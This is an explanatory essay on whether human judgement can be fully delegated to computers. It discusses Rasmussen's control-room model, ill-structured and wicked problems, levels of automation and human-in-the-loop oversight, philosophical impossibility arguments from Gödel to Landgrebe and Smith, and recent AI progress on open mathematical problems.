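# Can human judgement be fully delegated to computers? The debate and the human-in-the-loop answer

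## What would it mean to hand judgement over to a computer?

Computers have made decisions on people's behalf for decades. They hold aircraft at altitude, approve card payments and route parcels. In most of this work, somebody decided beforehand what the computer should do in each circumstance, or at least what would count as doing it well. Judgement, as the term is used here, is what people need when no habit or written rule fits the situation. They have to work out what is going on, decide what they want, and reason towards an answer. People have long disputed whether they can hand that work over to computers entirely. The question became a practical one when companies began to sell AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

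### Skill, rule and knowledge in a control room

A useful account of when habit and rules are no longer enough comes from industrial engineering. In 1983 Jens Rasmussen, of the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, published *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, a paper on human performance. By then, automation handled the normal running of large plants, while staff maintained the machinery and dealt with whatever the designers had not foreseen. Rasmussen wanted control-room designers to be able to predict how people would behave in those unforeseen situations.

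During normal operation, a chemical plant operator adjusts a valve to keep the needle of a flowmeter on the same pipe at its set point. She does this while thinking about something else, and could not say how far she turns the valve when the needle drifts by a given amount. Rasmussen calls this skill-based behaviour.

Then an alarm sounds, and she follows the procedure for it by closing the valve and looking at the meter. The needle still shows some flow, in which case the procedure is to recalibrate the meter. This is rule-based behaviour. She recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, which she may have learned from experience, a colleague or a manual. She can state the rule if asked, but she need not have its goal in mind, because the goal is built into the rule.

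After recalibration the meter still shows flow through a closed valve. The pressure in a nearby tank is dropping, and a pump that should be idle is warm. Nobody foresaw this combination, and no procedure covers it. The operator has to think about what the pipe, the valve and the pump actually do, and what could make them behave like this together, such as a leak. She works out what she most needs to achieve, thinks of several plans, and tests each against that goal, either by trying it or by running it through a mental model of the plant. This is knowledge-based behaviour, the kind of judgement people have in mind when they ask whether a computer could take over.

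Rasmussen used a flowmeter to show that one instrument can serve as a signal (a quantity to track), a sign (a cue for a rule) or a symbol (something to reason with), even when the needle looks the same. Which one it is depends on what the person looking at it intends and expects, and switching between them is hard. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, one operator told Congress that he had taken a high reading to mean too much water in the system, because he was interpreting the gauge through the emergency procedure. Another recalled that "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by". The operators kept looking for a procedure that no one had written, so judgement must also include noticing when no rule applies.

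In Rasmussen's scheme, the category a task falls into depends on the experience of whoever is doing it. Practice turns reasoning into rules and rules into skill, so an event that baffles a trainee may be routine for a veteran. The same goes for computers. A system with records of ten thousand plant failures might recognise an event the operator has never seen, but be unable to handle one she knows well. Rasmussen also did not think people were especially good at knowledge-based reasoning. They can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once, prefer chains of simple steps, and seldom go back to try another approach.

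Rasmussen also argues that an event counts as a fault only in relation to what the plant is for. Physics explains why a pipe leaks, but not why the leak is a fault. Any person or computer judging the situation therefore needs to understand the plant's purpose as well as its pipework.

### Problems that start without a finish line

A problem is open-ended if its goal, limits or test of success are still partly unsettled when the work begins. A problem can be new without being open-ended. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture has no procedure to follow, but what counts as success is already settled, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line.

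Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gave the classic treatment. Simon, one of the founders of AI research, began with the features that people expect of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for a solution and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. It can represent the possible moves.
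4. It can represent any knowledge it might pick up along the way.
5. If the problem concerns the physical world, the representation matches the world's laws exactly.
6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computing.

Designing a house meets almost none of these criteria. In Simon's example, the client has mentioned the size of the family and a budget, which the architect "will multiply by 1.5 or 2" before accepting it. No test yet exists for whether a design is right. Nobody could list all the options either, since the possible materials alone range from field stone to ice and camel's hides. The finished building will also differ from the plans. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

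Simon concluded that a computer could do such work, because the architect never faces the whole problem at once. Thinking of a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, the structure brings to mind roofing and utilities, and eventually the architect has a small, well-defined problem, such as choosing a heating system that will keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is five below zero outside. While solving it, the architect recalls new requirements, or gets them from a handbook or a specialist. These change the larger problem, and the cycle repeats. Simon described the result as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large, and saw no reason why a computer with a big enough memory could not work in the same way.

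Simon also found that problems that looked well-structured were less so than they seemed. A proof may depend on an idea from outside the notation used to state the theorem. Chess has a clear goal, but the programs of 1973 could only maximise a rough score, which did not guarantee a win. The boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is therefore vague, and it depends on how powerful the solver is.

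This is a strong argument, but it doesn't account for requirements that conflict. Simon explains how a solver gathers requirements that already exist in the architect's head, the client's or a reference book. Sometimes people hold conflicting requirements, and retrieving them won't reconcile them. Rittel and Webber (1973) made this complaint in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, published the same year. Horst Rittel taught design and Melvin Webber city planning, both at Berkeley, and they called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science. They argued that nobody can give a wicked problem a definitive description, and that a society whose members want different things has no undisputed public good to aim at and no objective definition of fairness. If a town is choosing a route for a bypass, for example, a faster computer will give it better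 traffic forecasts, but residents who all accept those forecasts can still disagree about which street ought to put up with the noise.

A target may also be missing because it has not formed yet. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) introduces the term "target emergence" for tasks in which the standard of success forms only as people respond to drafts, comparisons and alternatives. If a client has always wanted a big kitchen but never mentioned it, her target is hidden, and a computer that knew enough about her might guess it. If she finds out what she wants by turning down three sketches, there was no target to guess. The two cases are often hard to tell apart from the outside, and much of the debate about delegation depends on how common the second is.

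A decision may be hard to hand over because there is no rule for making it, or because there is no agreed test for judging it. At the leaking plant, the first problem can quickly turn into the second. While the operator only wants to find the leak, her problem is new but her goal is clear. If she can relieve the pressure only by venting fumes towards a village, she has to weigh a small, certain harm to the neighbours against a larger, possible harm to her colleagues, and the manual probably does not settle that choice.

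Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, apply these ideas to two manufacturing decisions. In one, a company checks car parts for paint flaws. The task is routine, the answer is accept or reject, mistakes are forgivable, and the company has thousands of past examples, so Marx and colleagues would normally leave it to the AI system. In the other, a company must choose a site for a new factory after a geopolitical upheaval. Here they would divide the work between the managers and the system. The system might screen locations or challenge the managers' reasoning, but they think it unlikely that it should run the whole decision. They class the goal of the factory decision as clear and measurable. That seems generous, because the inputs they list include taxes, logistics, political developments and the effect on the brand, and somebody has to decide how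 much each matters.

### Three things that "delegation" runs together

If the plant's owners install a computer that diagnoses faults, whether they have delegated the operator's judgement depends on which of three things they have handed over: the reasoning, the authority to make the final decision, or the responsibility for what follows.

A computer can do some of the reasoning behind a decision without having the authority to make it. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, imagine a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury. An AI system points out that the patient is diabetic and suggests that the physician reconsider. The physician may reply that relieving the patient's acute pain comes first, or may not have known about the diabetes and change the prescription. Either way, the computer has done some of the reasoning and the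 physician makes the decision. They compare this with a system that recommends videos, which takes people's corrections into account but chooses what to show. It has the authority to decide, even though it exchanges much the same sort of information with people as the medical system does.

People can also give a machine authority to act without giving it any judgement. A safety valve opens at a set pressure without anyone's approval, but nobody would say that it exercises judgement.

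Responsibility is also separate from reasoning and acting. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents verifiable identities, distinguishes owning an agent from delegating to it. The owner is the human who answers for the agent, while delegation gives the agent limited permission to act. In the paper's example, Alice owns a trading agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The agent can reason and act within those limits. Its permission ends when the period does, but Alice still owns it.

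Definitions of delegation differ on whether it includes responsibility. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, with no mention of responsibility. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a much wider definition that includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority. Someone who accepts the narrow definition can say that Alice has delegated her trading completely. Under the wide one she has not, and whether she could is a hard question about what it takes to be answerable for anything. It is clearer to use "delegation" for reasoning and authority together, and to ask about responsibility separately.

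Permissions like Alice's only partly determine how much judgement is handed over. *Babysitting AI Agents* notes that agents work from vague instructions in ordinary language, which gives them more discretion. With the same credit card and spending limit, an agent told to "buy a seat on the 9:40 to Lyon" has almost nothing to decide, while one told to "sort out my trip" has to work out what a good trip would be. Anyone who takes on an open-ended problem also has to set some of the goals.

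This also makes it hard to say which tasks are safe to hand over. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that tasks suited to automation are usually part of larger tasks that are not. For example, checking two drugs for a harmful interaction is well defined, but general medical diagnosis, which may include that check, is less so. Simon's distinction between small and large applies here too. A hospital might automate a hundred such checks and still leave the physician to decide which checks the patient needs and how to interpret the results.

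### Levels of automation and the loop

Engineers have long tried to describe how work is divided between people and machines. Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human–Computer Configurations*, trace the effort back to the psychologist Paul Fitts, who listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". J. C. R. Licklider's vision of a "man-machine symbiosis" is another early attempt at a division of labour. Fitts's lists encouraged engineers to ask whether a person or a machine should do a task, when often both had a part in it. Sheridan and Verplank responded with a ten-level scale of automation, the best-known version of which comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

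Three phrases common in arguments about AI can be matched to the scale. A human is in the loop if the process cannot finish without that person's contribution or approval. A human is on the loop if the computer acts by itself while the person watches and may step in. Otherwise the human is out of the loop. The scale does not use these phrases, so the matches in the right-hand column below are approximate.

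| Level | What the computer does | Where the human is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Working alone |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | On the loop, if there is time to undo the action |
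| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Out, unless the person asks in time |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it sees fit | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond, for example because they have left the room. At level 5 the computer does nothing, while at level 6 it goes ahead.

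A plant can have different levels of automation for different functions. Parasuraman and colleagues apply the scale separately to four of them: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The operator's plant might collect its readings without human help, rank its alarms with almost none, suggest one remedy, and then wait for her to turn the valve by hand. A reader would learn very little from a description of this plant as "70% automated".

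The scale mainly measures authority, not how hard the reasoning is, so a thermostat ranks near the top. The scale can also leave it unclear who is deciding. In a paper on automation in aviation, MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a mode in which the human concurs "but it is the system that decides and acts". This is roughly level 5, but one could equally say that the human decides, since nothing happens until she agrees. Which description is more accurate depends on what she does before she agrees, and the scale does not record that.

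"In the loop" has a similar problem. Natarajan and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers use the phrase for systems like the video recommender, in which people supply labels and corrections but the computer stays in charge. They would call the physician's assistant "AI-in-the-loop". So a company can truthfully tell its customers that a human is in the loop even if that human has no power to stop anything.

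Deeper objections concern the scale's assumptions. Dekker and Woods, whose criticism Mackeprang and colleagues report, reject the assumption that a machine can replace a person in a fixed workflow and leave everything else unchanged. Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves written that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. An operator who only approves recommendations has a different job from one who finds the faults, and after a few years may have different abilities. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to using a single line because it implies that more automation always reduces human control. Shneiderman thinks designers can aim for a lot of both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, and the person holding it still chooses the picture. This example suits the argument well, since focus has a fairly clear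 test of success and the photographer keeps the part that does not. It is less obvious that designers can combine high automation with high human control when the computer also proposes what to photograph.

### Could it, does it, should it, and does the human help?

If the owners of the chemical plant now proposed to let a computer deal with unforeseen faults on its own authority, people would argue, probably about several things at once.

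One question is whether any possible computer could judge such a situation. A failure by today's best system does not answer this, because a better one might succeed, but a single clear success would be strong evidence that a computer could. Another question is whether any computer does so now. Tests can answer that, and the answer should include the date of the tests.

Another question is whether the owners should be allowed to hand judgement over to a computer. Mackeprang and colleagues describe the shift from asking what engineers can automate to asking what they should. Capability matters to the second question but does not decide it. The villagers downwind might object to a computer weighing their safety against the plant's, even if it does so more carefully than any operator. Conversely, a mediocre computer might be the right choice for a remote pumping station that would otherwise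 be unstaffed at night.

Finally, opponents of the plan will say that the operator must stay involved. They usually assume that her involvement will make the decisions better or safer, or at least give someone a real say in them. That assumption is about people, including tired and hurried ones, so no fact about computers can establish it. If operators turned out to approve nearly everything the computer recommends, that would be a reason to doubt the safeguard, but not a reason to trust the computer.

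These questions are easy to confuse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that giving agents full autonomy, which would mean trusting them with moral decisions, "may not be something we ever choose to permit", because contemporary agents severely lack the capacity for such decisions. That is a good reason not to permit it now, but an argument for never permitting it would have to show either that no computer could acquire the capacity or that people should keep such decisions even from a computer that had it.

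## Is any part of human judgement beyond computers in principle?

For more than sixty years, philosophers and scientists have tried to prove that no computer could do everything a human mind does. The owners of the chemical plant would care what such a proof ruled out. It might show that a computer would sometimes make bad decisions about a leak, or only that the computer would not understand what it was deciding, however good its decisions were.

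John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) is only about understanding. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room and using a rule book to match Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols so well that people outside took his replies for a native speaker's. Philosophers still disagree about whether anything in the room understands Chinese. But the argument can't show that a computer would judge badly, because Searle assumes that the replies are good. Anyone who wants to show that judgement can't be delegated has to find cases where a computer's replies would be worse than a person's, or explain why good replies are not enough.

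### A truth that the computer cannot prove

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed to have found such a place. The argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier, and it runs as follows:

1. A computer works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions. Everything it can produce as true is therefore a theorem of some formal system, a fixed set of assumptions and rules of proof.
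2. Suppose the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and can handle simple arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved in this system".
3. If the system proved that sentence, it could also prove that it had done so, and would contradict itself. So it does not prove the sentence, which makes the sentence true.
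4. A person can follow this reasoning and see that the sentence is true, though the computer can never produce it.
5. The same goes for every other computer, so no computer is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer can add the missing sentence to the computer's assumptions, but the new system has an unprovable sentence of its own. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the engineer first presents any machine, and Lucas then finds the sentence that machine cannot prove.

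The usual reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that step 4 claims too much. A person can see only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the computer can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows how to check this for a system as complicated as a human mind. Experts can be wrong about consistency even for systems they designed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* recounts that in 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the theorem would not apply to a system of Church's own. Two other logicians later proved that system inconsistent.

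Lucas anticipated this objection and answered that people must assume they are consistent in order to think at all, and that they correct contradictions when they notice them. This is reasonable, but needing to assume consistency doesn't prove it, and a computer's designers could make the same assumption about their machine.

Alan Turing replied to the Gödel argument before Lucas made it. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes a passage from the late 1940s in which Turing noted that the argument applies only to a machine that never makes errors, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he added that a person who stumps one machine has beaten only that machine, and that there was "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas replied that the issue was whether minds and machines are the same, not which is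 superior.

That reply concedes most of the case for delegation. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and that the question on which they fail is trivial. An operator dealing with a leak never needs to prove a Gödel sentence. Lucas even allowed that engineers might one day build something complex enough to get Gödel's question right. He said it would then be a mind and no longer count as a machine, but the plant's owners could still buy one and delegate decisions to it.

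The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer can reproduce. His *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a broad version of the argument and a more nuanced one. J. Mark Bishop explains in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) that the nuanced version is for readers who suspect that mathematicians blindly follow a rule book too complex for them to understand. That suspicion is hard to dispel, and the philosopher Paul Benacerraf had already argued in 1967 that a person might well be a computer and be unable to find out which one.

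Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody could ever solve. He believed the first, but accepted that his theorem leaves both possibilities open. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness to language models, similarly concludes that if human mathematical reasoning is a finite system of rules, it has the same limit as the models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a "wide consensus" that the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fail.

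### Skills that nobody can write down

Rasmussen's operator could not say how far she turns the valve when the needle drifts. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that much of human knowledge is like this. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People pick out a familiar face among thousands but can't say how, and cyclists keep their balance without knowing the physics. This suggests an argument that computers cannot acquire human skills, because a computer can do only what somebody has spelled out for it and people cannot spell out their skills.

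Hubert Dreyfus took the idea further in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that even knowing what a chair is depends on having a body that bends in the right places and gets tired, and on having grown up among people who sit at tables. A programmer who tried to write all this down as facts would need more facts to specify when each one applied, and so on without end. On Dreyfus's account, experts see what a situation calls for against a background they have never put into words, rather than applying rules faster than beginners do. If so, even the operator's step-by-step reasoning about the leak depends on that background, which made the warm pump seem odd to her in the first place.

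Turing had considered a version of this objection in 1950, which held that nobody can write rules for every circumstance. Drivers might have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but no rule for a fault that makes both appear together. Turing accepted that no complete set of rules of conduct exists. But people's behaviour could still obey laws of nature, which might determine what a driver does at the broken light even if nobody can state them. Turing also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, and expected that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it.

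Engineers now do roughly that. In machine learning, a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody tells it how to distinguish a cat from a dog. Phones recognise faces, which was Polanyi's own example of tacit knowledge. The premise of the argument from tacit knowledge, that people must describe an ability before a computer can have it, turned out to be false.

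Neither side in this dispute has a good forecasting record. In 1957 Herbert Simon announced that the problems machines could handle would "in a visible future" be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (quoted in van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). In 1965 he predicted that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. He and Allen Newell had also expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty for one to beat the human champion in a match. Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day in a 1965 report, then lost a game to one in 1967. He was right that hand-written rules would not give machines the abilities Simon expected, but anyone who concluded that computers could not gain them another way was mistaken.

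In the 1992 edition, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks, which learn from examples, might escape the objection about rules. But there are countless ways to generalise from any set of examples, and he thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs.

Part of that argument still holds, because networks do sometimes treat cases as alike that no person would group together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and argues that such failures do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. They would still worry the owners of a chemical plant, who would want to know in advance what kinds of mistakes to expect.

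A body seems less necessary than Dreyfus thought, because a computer can learn from what people with bodies have written, drawn and filmed. A body is still useful, because the operator can touch anything in the building, while a computer would have needed a thermometer on the pump to notice that it was warm. That is a good reason to install more sensors or buy a robot, but it doesn't show that a computer could never judge what the warmth meant.

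### Knowing what to ignore

The operator also knows, without checking, that the pump's colour and the day of the week have nothing to do with the leak, but explaining how anyone knows this is harder than it seems.

AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the difficulty the frame problem in 1969. While trying to describe actions in formal logic, they found that they had to list everything an action leaves unchanged. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add that somebody who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Logicians have since found compact ways to say that most things stay as they are, so this narrow version of the problem is more or less solved.

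Philosophers saw a larger problem behind it. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) describes a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still working through irrelevant ones, such as the fact that the walls will keep their colour if it moves the wagon. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, sits outside the room identifying thousands of them to ignore.

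The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that there is no way to limit the search in advance, because anything a person knows might bear on anything else. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of a person who plays chess, wonders why the opponent has angrily left the room, and uses the episode years later in a novel.

This would prove impossibility only if a reasoner must either check everything or have a guarantee that it has skipped nothing important. People have no such guarantee. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, attended to the wrong things. A computer that guesses what matters would match a good operator if it guessed wrong about as often.

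Large language models make such guesses with an operation called attention. For each piece of text, the model uses what it learned in training to compute a weight for every earlier piece in its working context, and it draws most heavily on the pieces with the largest weights. In a sense this is the exhaustive checking that doomed Dennett's robot, except that each check is a quick multiplication and the computer does vast numbers of them at once. But the context has a limited size, so something has to select what goes into it, much as memory does for Simon's architect. Systems can fail at this, but the question is then how often they miss something important, which nobody can settle by argument alone.

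### A proof about learning from people

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking may be a kind of computation, but they claim to prove that nobody could feasibly build a copy of it by learning from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. Ingenia draws samples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

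Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description the situation needs. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a person might show any of 5, random choice succeeds 5% of the time. Ingenia has to beat that rate by a margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. The method is also allowed to fail quite often. These requirements are deliberately very weak, so that a proof that Ingenia can't meet them would apply even more strongly to real engineers.

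The proof connects Ingenia's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives pairs, each containing a string of bits and a single bit, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists if, as most computer scientists believe, NP-hard problems have none.

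If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, somebody could feed it the pairs from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, and test the resulting program on new pairs. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there probably is none. The method would therefore solve a puzzle that has no efficient solution, so the method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems produced in the short run are "at best decoys".

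Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. D describes what people do in the main text, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the peculiar ones in the puzzle. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still be useless on the puzzle, and then there is no contradiction. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For example, people who play chess mostly make legal moves.

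Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things computers already do. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, the same steps would prove that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. Computers have done so since 2012. The steps would even prove that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

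This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but, as Guerzhoy notes, it does not show that learning human behaviour is feasible. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn, even for a method whose built-in assumptions suit it.

Even if somebody repaired the theorem, it would still be about producing *human-like* behaviour. The owners of the plant need a computer that finds the leak, not one that imitates operators, and it would be even better if it found the leak in a way that would never occur to a person. A repaired theorem would matter more for open-ended problems, such as a design whose only test is the client's approval. A computer that could not predict people even slightly better than chance would struggle with those.

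### Systems that nobody can model

While Guerzhoy stresses how much structure there is in human behaviour, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that it lacks the kind of structure that mathematics can capture. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their book, now in its second edition, is probably the most ambitious recent attempt to show that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review of the first edition, breaks the case into steps that come to roughly this:

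1. To build AGI, engineers would have to emulate the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
2. That system is a complex one. It never settles into equilibrium, its parts depend on one another and on their surroundings, and it keeps developing new behaviour.
3. Mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough for a computer to emulate them.
4. So nobody can build AGI on a computer.

If this argument worked, it would establish more than Lucas's or Searle's. Computers would judge badly when something new happens, which is when people most need judgement.

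The technical part concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected holding is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 50p.

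Machine learning relies on future cases coming from the same distribution as past ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and good results on old data don't guarantee good results on new data.

There is indeed no guarantee, but the gamble is an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith because a computer can model it perfectly, as the figures above show. They say that real complex systems are much less regular, which is surely true. Still, the gamble shows that non-ergodicity alone does not put something beyond a computer. They also have to show that nobody could ever find an adequate model.

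Critics have replied that the brain is a physical system, and that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, according to a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They add that a simulation of one brain would not predict the open world around it. They claim that nobody can get the equations for a complex system, not that the system would be uncomputable if somebody knew them.

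Landgrebe and Smith's argument is therefore a claim about what people can find out. William Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that their book establishes only a practical impossibility using current mathematics, and that a perfect model may not be necessary anyway. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith had themselves compared AI to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather. A harbour master can still use a forecast to decide when to close the port, even if it gets every individual gust wrong.

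The weakest step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is probably the one about emulation. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic events "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. But if a brain copes with the world without a mathematical model of it, then coping does not require such a model. The argument then depends on the claim that only a faithful copy of a brain could cope. They support this by pointing out that intoxication or disease in part of the system is enough to impair thinking. This shows that brains need all their parts, but it is weak evidence that a system made of different parts could not cope.

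They also have a newer argument, about practical intelligence that operates below consciousness. They say computers cannot acquire it because "no pertinent training data could ever be made available". This restates Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge as a claim about data. The claim may well be true of the data that companies have now, but "ever" is harder to defend, since people can record movement, force and sound, and a robot can collect its own data by trying things.

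To their credit, Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad test cannot show that an ability is absent. They cite an audit in which OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which made the model look worse than it was. But Landgrebe and Smith do predict that AI systems will not cope with sequences of text that are missing from their training material. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and those proofs were not in any training material. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics, unlike the world, has fixed rules. In that case the prediction needs testing on messier problems, and it would help if they said in advance which results would change their minds.

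### Reckoning, and having something at stake

Landgrebe and Smith also say that machines will never have a will. A similar idea is central to *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist. The book distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, from judgement, which Cantwell Smith describes as deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. Reckoning works on representations, such as the gauge reading for a water tank, while judgement requires caring about what they stand for, such as whether there really is water in the tank. Someone who cares about that will doubt the gauge, the procedure or even their own categories when these stop fitting the world. Cantwell Smith leaves open whether a machine could ever do this, but argues that no approach to AI proposed so far will lead to it.

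A stake, in this sense, is an interest in getting things right, not in who wins. People generally want an arbitrator with nothing to gain from the outcome, and Cantwell Smith would agree that judgement should be dispassionate. But having a stake is not enough for good judgement. The operators at Three Mile Island had every reason to care about the water, since they were in the plant, and they still trusted the procedure despite the possibility that it did not apply.

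Whether a stake is *necessary* depends on what caring involves. Part of caring is behaviour: comparing the gauge with other evidence, noticing that the categories no longer fit, and refusing to settle for an answer that merely looks right. Computers that cannot do these things will judge badly in unfamiliar situations, but engineers can try to build systems that do them and test whether they succeed. Caring may also mean that the outcome matters to the computer, as an explosion would matter to the operator. A computer might lack that and still find every leak. In this second sense, the argument implies that the computer neither understands nor is committed to what it does, but it does not establish how good the computer's decisions are.

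The argument is more persuasive when the operator has to choose between venting fumes towards the village and putting her colleagues at risk. There is no agreed test for that choice, and many people would feel that whoever makes it should know what it is like to be hurt, or to have hurt someone. This could be a claim about who *should* decide, as it was for Joseph Weizenbaum, an early critic of AI, in which case it does not depend on what computers can do. If the claim is that a computer without a stake would choose worse, one objection is that people regularly decide well on behalf of others. A lawyer can give good advice without sharing a client's fear of prison, but has to find out what the client is afraid of. A computer could try to do the same for the villagers and the workers. If they worked out what they could accept only as they saw the options, the computer would have to keep asking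 them until the decision was made.

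## How well do computers now handle open-ended problems?

Most recent tests of computers on open-ended problems are about scientific research. AI companies hope to automate their own research, so many people want to know how close they are.

Research is also a good test case for judgement, because it mixes well-defined problems with open-ended ones. A researcher has to choose a question, design a way to answer it, carry it out and judge the result. The operator at the chemical plant does much the same when she decides that the leak matters more than the other alarms, thinks of a check, carries it out and judges whether to believe the gauge. A computer might do one of these jobs very well and another badly, so the plant's owners couldn't learn much from a single score for "research ability".

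### Mathematics, where the question comes with a test

An open problem in mathematics is a question that someone has already chosen and stated precisely, and a correct proof settles it. Computers now do extremely well on such problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

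Djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be done by searching through a huge number of candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the past decade.

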